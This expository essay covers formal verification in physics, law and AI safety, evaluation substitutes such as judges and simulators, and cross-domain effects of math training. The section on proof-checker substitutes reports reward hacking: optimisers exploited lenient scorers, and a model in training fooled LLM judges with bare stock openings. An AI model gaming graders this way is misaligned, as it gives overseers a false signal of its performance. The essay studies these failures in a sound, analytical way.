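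$$\theta = \frac{Kp}{1 + Kp}, \qquad K = \frac{a}{b}.$$

A prose derivation simply divides by $b$ and by $1 + Kp$. In Lean the author has to show that neither is zero.

Research-level physics is harder to formalise, partly because physicists often leave their definitions open. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, give the example of the path integral, a central tool of quantum field theory whose definition involves many choices that papers rarely state. They therefore formalised a case that mathematicians had already made rigorous, a quantum field in four dimensions whose particles don't interact. General-purpose coding assistants wrote much of the Lean code. The first version assumed three known theorems without proof, and later contributors proved them or found ways to avoid them. Constructing an interacting theory of the kind that describes the strong nuclear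 force is part of a Millennium Prize problem.

### An error about the Higgs field

Formalisation has already exposed a substantial error in a physics paper. The Higgs field gives elementary particles their mass, and physicists have long studied an extension of the standard theory with two such fields. The extension makes sense only if its potential energy has a lower bound. In 2006 Maniatis and three colleagues published a test for this in a paper that became a standard reference. Tooby-Smith (2026) chose that paper for *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* because it looked easy to formalise and unlikely to be wrong.

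In suitable variables, the potential at a distance $r > 0$ in the direction $k$, a vector of length at most 1, is

$$V = r\,J_2(k) + r^2 J_4(k).$$

Stability means that a single number $c$ satisfies $V \geq c$ for every $r$ and every direction $k$. The 2006 paper replaced this with a condition on each direction separately: either $J_4(k) > 0$, or $J_4(k) = 0$ and $J_2(k) \geq 0$. This condition gives $V$ a lower bound in each direction, but the bounds can become arbitrarily low as the direction changes.

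Tooby-Smith's counterexample has $J_2 = k_2$ and $J_4 = (1 - k_1)^2$. Here $J_4$ is zero only when $k_1 = 1$. Since $k$ has length at most 1, $k_2$ is then zero too, and the condition holds. Now take the directions $k = (\cos t, -\sin t, 0)$ for small $t > 0$. The lowest value of $V$ along such a direction is

$$-\frac{J_2^2}{4J_4} = -\frac{\sin^2 t}{4(1 - \cos t)^2},$$

which is about $-100$ for $t = 0.1$ and about $-10{,}000$ for $t = 0.01$. No single $c$ lies below all of these values, so the potential is unstable.

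The error affects only potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists use just the $J_4$ part of the test, which is correct. Tooby-Smith therefore expects little damage to later work, but finds it worrying that one of the first research papers in physics that anyone tried to formalise contained such an error. One paper is far too small a sample to estimate an error rate, but it shows that a well-defined mathematical claim can stay wrong in the physics literature for twenty years. AI played no large part in finding the error, though such checks should become more common as formalisation becomes easier.

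### From the model to the bridge

A physical statement can also lose its content when it is translated into Lean. Gauss's law for gravity relates the gravitational field on a closed surface to the mass inside. The usual proof integrates an equation for the field over the enclosed volume, then converts the volume integral into a surface integral. *FormalScience* (2026) shows a Lean version in which the surface integral $S$ and the two volume integrals $V_1$ and $V_2$ are just real numbers. Its hypotheses include $S = V_1$ and $V_1 = 4\pi G V_2$, and its conclusion is $S = 4\pi G V_2$. The theorem is true and the proof is a substitution, but the Lean statement no longer contains the surface, the volume or the integrals.

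Careful reviewers can catch this kind of mistake by reading the statement. Even a perfect translation leaves a further question, which is whether the model fits the world. Suppose engineers model a bridge as a beam 20 metres long, supported at both ends, that can withstand a bending moment of 5,000 kilonewton-metres. If a load of $w$ kilonewtons per metre is spread evenly over the beam, the largest bending moment is $w \cdot 20^2/8$. This Lean theorem says that the bridge is safe for loads of up to 100 kilonewtons per metre:

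```lean
theorem bridge_safe (w : ℝ) (h : w ≤ 100) :
    w * 20 ^ 2 / 8 ≤ 5000 := by
  linarith
```

The proof correctly derives the conclusion from the load model, but it doesn't establish whether traffic spreads its weight evenly. The same total load, 2,000 kilonewtons, concentrated at the middle of the bridge would produce a moment of $2000 \cdot 20/4 = 10{,}000$, twice what the beam can bear. A better model could include concentrated loads, but it would still omit something. For example, the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge treated wind as a steady sideways pressure, and in 1940 a wind of about 40 miles an hour set the bridge twisting until it collapsed.

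Engineers deal with this by measuring real traffic, testing materials and adding safety margins. A formal proof makes the assumptions explicit, so engineers know what to measure.

### Law and the meaning of "vehicle"

Tax and benefit rules are the most promising part of the law for formalisation, because many of them already describe a calculation. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language designed for such rules. One of its examples is section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people who sell their home exclude up to \$250,000 of the gain from their taxable income if they owned the home and used it as their principal residence for at least two of the previous five years. The limit is \$500,000 for couples who file jointly and meet some further conditions.

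Statutes often state a general rule first and its exceptions much later. Catala, a programming language for law, copies this structure so that lawyers can compare the program with the text paragraph by paragraph. Each rule has a condition, a result and a list of exceptions. If no exception applies and the condition holds, the program returns the rule's result. If exactly one exception applies, it returns that exception's result, and if more than one applies, it reports a conflict. For example, US tax law excludes up to \$250,000 of gain from the sale of a home, and an exception raises the limit to \$500,000 for qualifying couples. On a gain of \$300,000, a single seller therefore owes tax on \$50,000 and a qualifying couple owes none.

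The team also encoded the rules for French family benefits and, in doing so, found an error in the official implementation. As with the Higgs result, this succeeded because the rules were precise enough to show that a calculation did not follow them.

The program can't determine whether a house was the seller's principal residence. If the seller divides the year between two houses, the answer under US regulations depends on all the facts and circumstances, such as where the family lives and which address appears on tax returns. A person has to weigh these and enter yes or no.

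The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of legal terms "open texture". His example, from 1958, is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. It clearly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. We can easily write the rule as a formula:

$$\forall x\,\big(\mathrm{Vehicle}(x) \land \mathrm{InPark}(x) \to \mathrm{Forbidden}(x)\big).$$

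Neither "the skates are forbidden" nor its negation follows from this formula and the fact that someone is skating in the park. Lawmakers could settle the case by adding a definition, for example that a vehicle is anything with wheels and a motor, but this definition would ban electric wheelchairs.

Lon Fuller replied to Hart that even the clear cases depend on the purpose of a rule. Suppose veterans want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule was meant to keep it out. A more exact definition of "vehicle" doesn't help, because the doubt is about the rule's purpose.

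A legislature could make the formal text legally binding, which would remove any mismatch between the law and its encoding. Officials would still have to classify the facts, and courts would still face cases like the truck. These problems matter more in some areas of law than in others. Most people have only one home, so a program can handle most sales under section 121. In a negligence case, the parties usually dispute whether someone took reasonable care, so checking the deductions that follow from the answer would help them little.

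### Proving that an AI system is safe

Some researchers want to prove bounds on what an AI system will do. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. The result might have the form

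$$P_W(\text{harm} \mid \pi) \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $W$ is the world model, $\pi$ is the system's way of choosing actions and $\varepsilon$ is a small number.

The system can remain an opaque neural network. In one version of the idea, it submits each plan with a proof that the plan is safe, and a simple gatekeeper carries out only plans whose proofs pass the check. Nobody then has to trust the network, just as nobody has to trust a language model that writes Lean tactics.

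Researchers have proved such bounds for small networks with exact specifications. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied a prototype system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. It consists of 45 networks of 300 neurons each, which take inputs such as the other aircraft's distance, angle and speed. They proved that certain networks never give certain kinds of bad advice across whole ranges of these inputs, and found one network that violated a desired property. The proofs don't cover whether the sensors work or the pilots follow the advice. In 2024 Britain's research agency ARIA began a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the wider approach. No one has published a comparable proof for a general-purpose language model acting in the open world.

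The main objection concerns the world model. Suppose the model's probability for any event may be wrong by up to $\delta$. The proof then guarantees only that

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \pi) \leq \varepsilon + \delta.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and $\delta$ is 1%, the guarantee is about 1%, and a better proof would not improve it. A system that searches for high-payoff plans may also choose plans that look safe only because the model is wrong about them.

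Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using models conservatively, for example by requiring the bound to hold in every one of a large set of plausible models. This helps if at least one of them is close to the truth, but fewer useful plans will pass as the set grows. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that strong guarantees about events in the world would require models and measurements, for instance of human biology, that nobody has. The specification is also a problem. Belle and Marcus, who favour symbolic methods, warn that formal approaches may miss harms that can't be quantified.

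These objections don't rule out the method where engineers already have models they trust, such as models of an electrical grid or a machine in a closed factory. They apply much more strongly to a proof that a chatbot will never manipulate anyone, because that proof would require a model of the people the chatbot talks to and a definition of manipulation.

### Substitutes for a proof checker

Researchers can train and test AI systems without proofs if they have another way to evaluate the output, commonly numerical scores, simulators, experiments or judges.

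Like FunSearch, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) has language models write programs and builds on those with the best numerical scores. One problem it worked on was how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions the best known arrangement had 592, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. A computer can check the 593 positions exactly, so here the score amounts to a proof that 593 balls fit, though it gives no evidence that 594 don't.

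The scoring program has to be strict, because the search will exploit any leniency. A program that tolerates tiny overlaps to allow for rounding errors may give a high score to an impossible arrangement. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and repeatedly had to close loopholes of this kind.

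A simulator can score a robot's walk or an aircraft's wing, but a good score shows only that the design works in the simulator. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) collected many anecdotes of failure in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, including simulated creatures that moved by exploiting errors in the software's physics. Testing a design in several independent simulators makes such errors harder to exploit, unless the simulators share simplifications.

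Experiments test the real world, but they are slow, and they establish only what someone measured under the test conditions. A system or a company can optimise the measured quantity and still miss the goal. Around 1980, doctors began treating heart patients with drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming this would prevent deaths. In a later large trial that measured deaths, 63 of 755 patients on one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

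In drug design, several substitutes for a formal language can work together. Chemists can't write down exactly what makes a molecule a good drug, and there may be as many as $10^{60}$ small molecules to choose from. Srinivasan and colleagues have a symbolic program learn an approximate description from a few known drugs, in one case only five. A language model then proposes molecules, and the program rejects those that don't fit the description. Some of the molecules had predicted binding strengths similar to those of leading clinical candidates, and experts judged several worth making in the laboratory. The program checks only that a molecule fits the learned description, so experiments are still needed to determine whether it works as a drug.

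To grade a language model's essays, legal advice or medical explanations, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. An expert or another language model does the grading. A high grade shows that the grader found the criteria satisfied, but an answer can mention every item on the list and still be wrong. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that several model graders accepted "answers" consisting of a single colon or an opening phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". They noticed this when a model in training stopped solving problems and wrote only such openings.

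Exact checkers can help train better judges. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to label each step in 10,634 prose proofs as right or wrong. Judges trained on these labels did better on four of five tests than judges trained on a well-known set of human labels, and they don't need Lean to grade a new proof. The paper suggests that test suites for code or scientific simulators could play the same role for other tasks. But the resulting judge can still be wrong, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) argues that a learned score is weaker evidence than a proof assistant's check.

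### Does training on mathematics help elsewhere?

If practising mathematics taught a model to reason well in general, fields without a checker of their own would benefit too. Several groups have tested whether it does by training a model on mathematics alone and measuring how its other abilities change.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested over 20 publicly available models and found that most of those with strong mathematics scores had not improved as much in other areas. They then trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in two ways on the same problems. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers also improved most of the model's other abilities. Training it to imitate a stronger model's written solutions damaged some of those abilities, and its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%.

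*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the reinforcement learning with the same starting model and problems from the same collection, and added a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The table gives percentage scores before and after training on mathematics alone.

| Test | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
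|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | Not tested | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

Mathematics scores improved in every case, but the other effects vary in size and direction. The same training made Qwen worse at using tools and Gemma better. In the first row, the two groups tested the same untrained Qwen model on the same mathematics test and got results 15 points apart, so the scores also depend heavily on the testing procedure.

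Training on the field itself usually works much better than training on mathematics. In *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a smaller Qwen model gained 9 points on GPQA after training on mathematics and 27 after training on science questions. The 9-point gain, from 10.7% to 19.6%, may not reflect better scientific reasoning. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the model may mostly have learned to finish its answers in the required form. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, training on mathematics led to a score of 30%, and training on such puzzles led to 98%.

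Earlier studies also found mixed results. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised the average puzzle score from 9% to between 21% and 24% but made the models worse at programming. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, programming and science benefit from training in other areas, while logic, simulation and questions about tables benefit little. One possible reason is that pretraining already covers a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so further training in almost any area helps models use what they learned.

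Cheng and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the mixed results. In their simplified model, the system first picks a strategy $z$ and then carries it out. Suppose it trains on one kind of problem, $x$, and we test it on another, $x'$. The probabilities of the strategies on the new problem then change according to

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(z \mid x') \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(z \mid x') \left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(z \mid x)}\right]^{c},$$

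where $c$ measures how similar the two problems look to the system. Take two strategies, working an answer out and looking it up, which the system at first uses equally often on both kinds of problem. Training on mathematics shifts the odds on $x$ to 9 to 1 in favour of working it out. With $c = \tfrac12$, the odds on $x'$ become $\sqrt{9} = 3$ to 1. That helps if $x'$ is a physics calculation. If $x'$ is a question about a current regulation that the system should look up, the chance of the right strategy has fallen from 50% to 25%.

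Huan, Cheng, Yang and their colleagues trained models with at most 14 billion parameters and rewarded correct final answers, so their experiments are not direct evidence about the largest models or about training on Lean proofs. The results suggest that a field needs its own practice problems and that the order of training matters. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score was 12.9 points lower than after training on science alone. When they reversed the order, it was 2.5 points higher than after science alone. Mixing mathematics, science and logic from the start gave scores of 40% on science and 95% on logic, each higher than after training on that subject alone, but the mathematics score was about two points lower.
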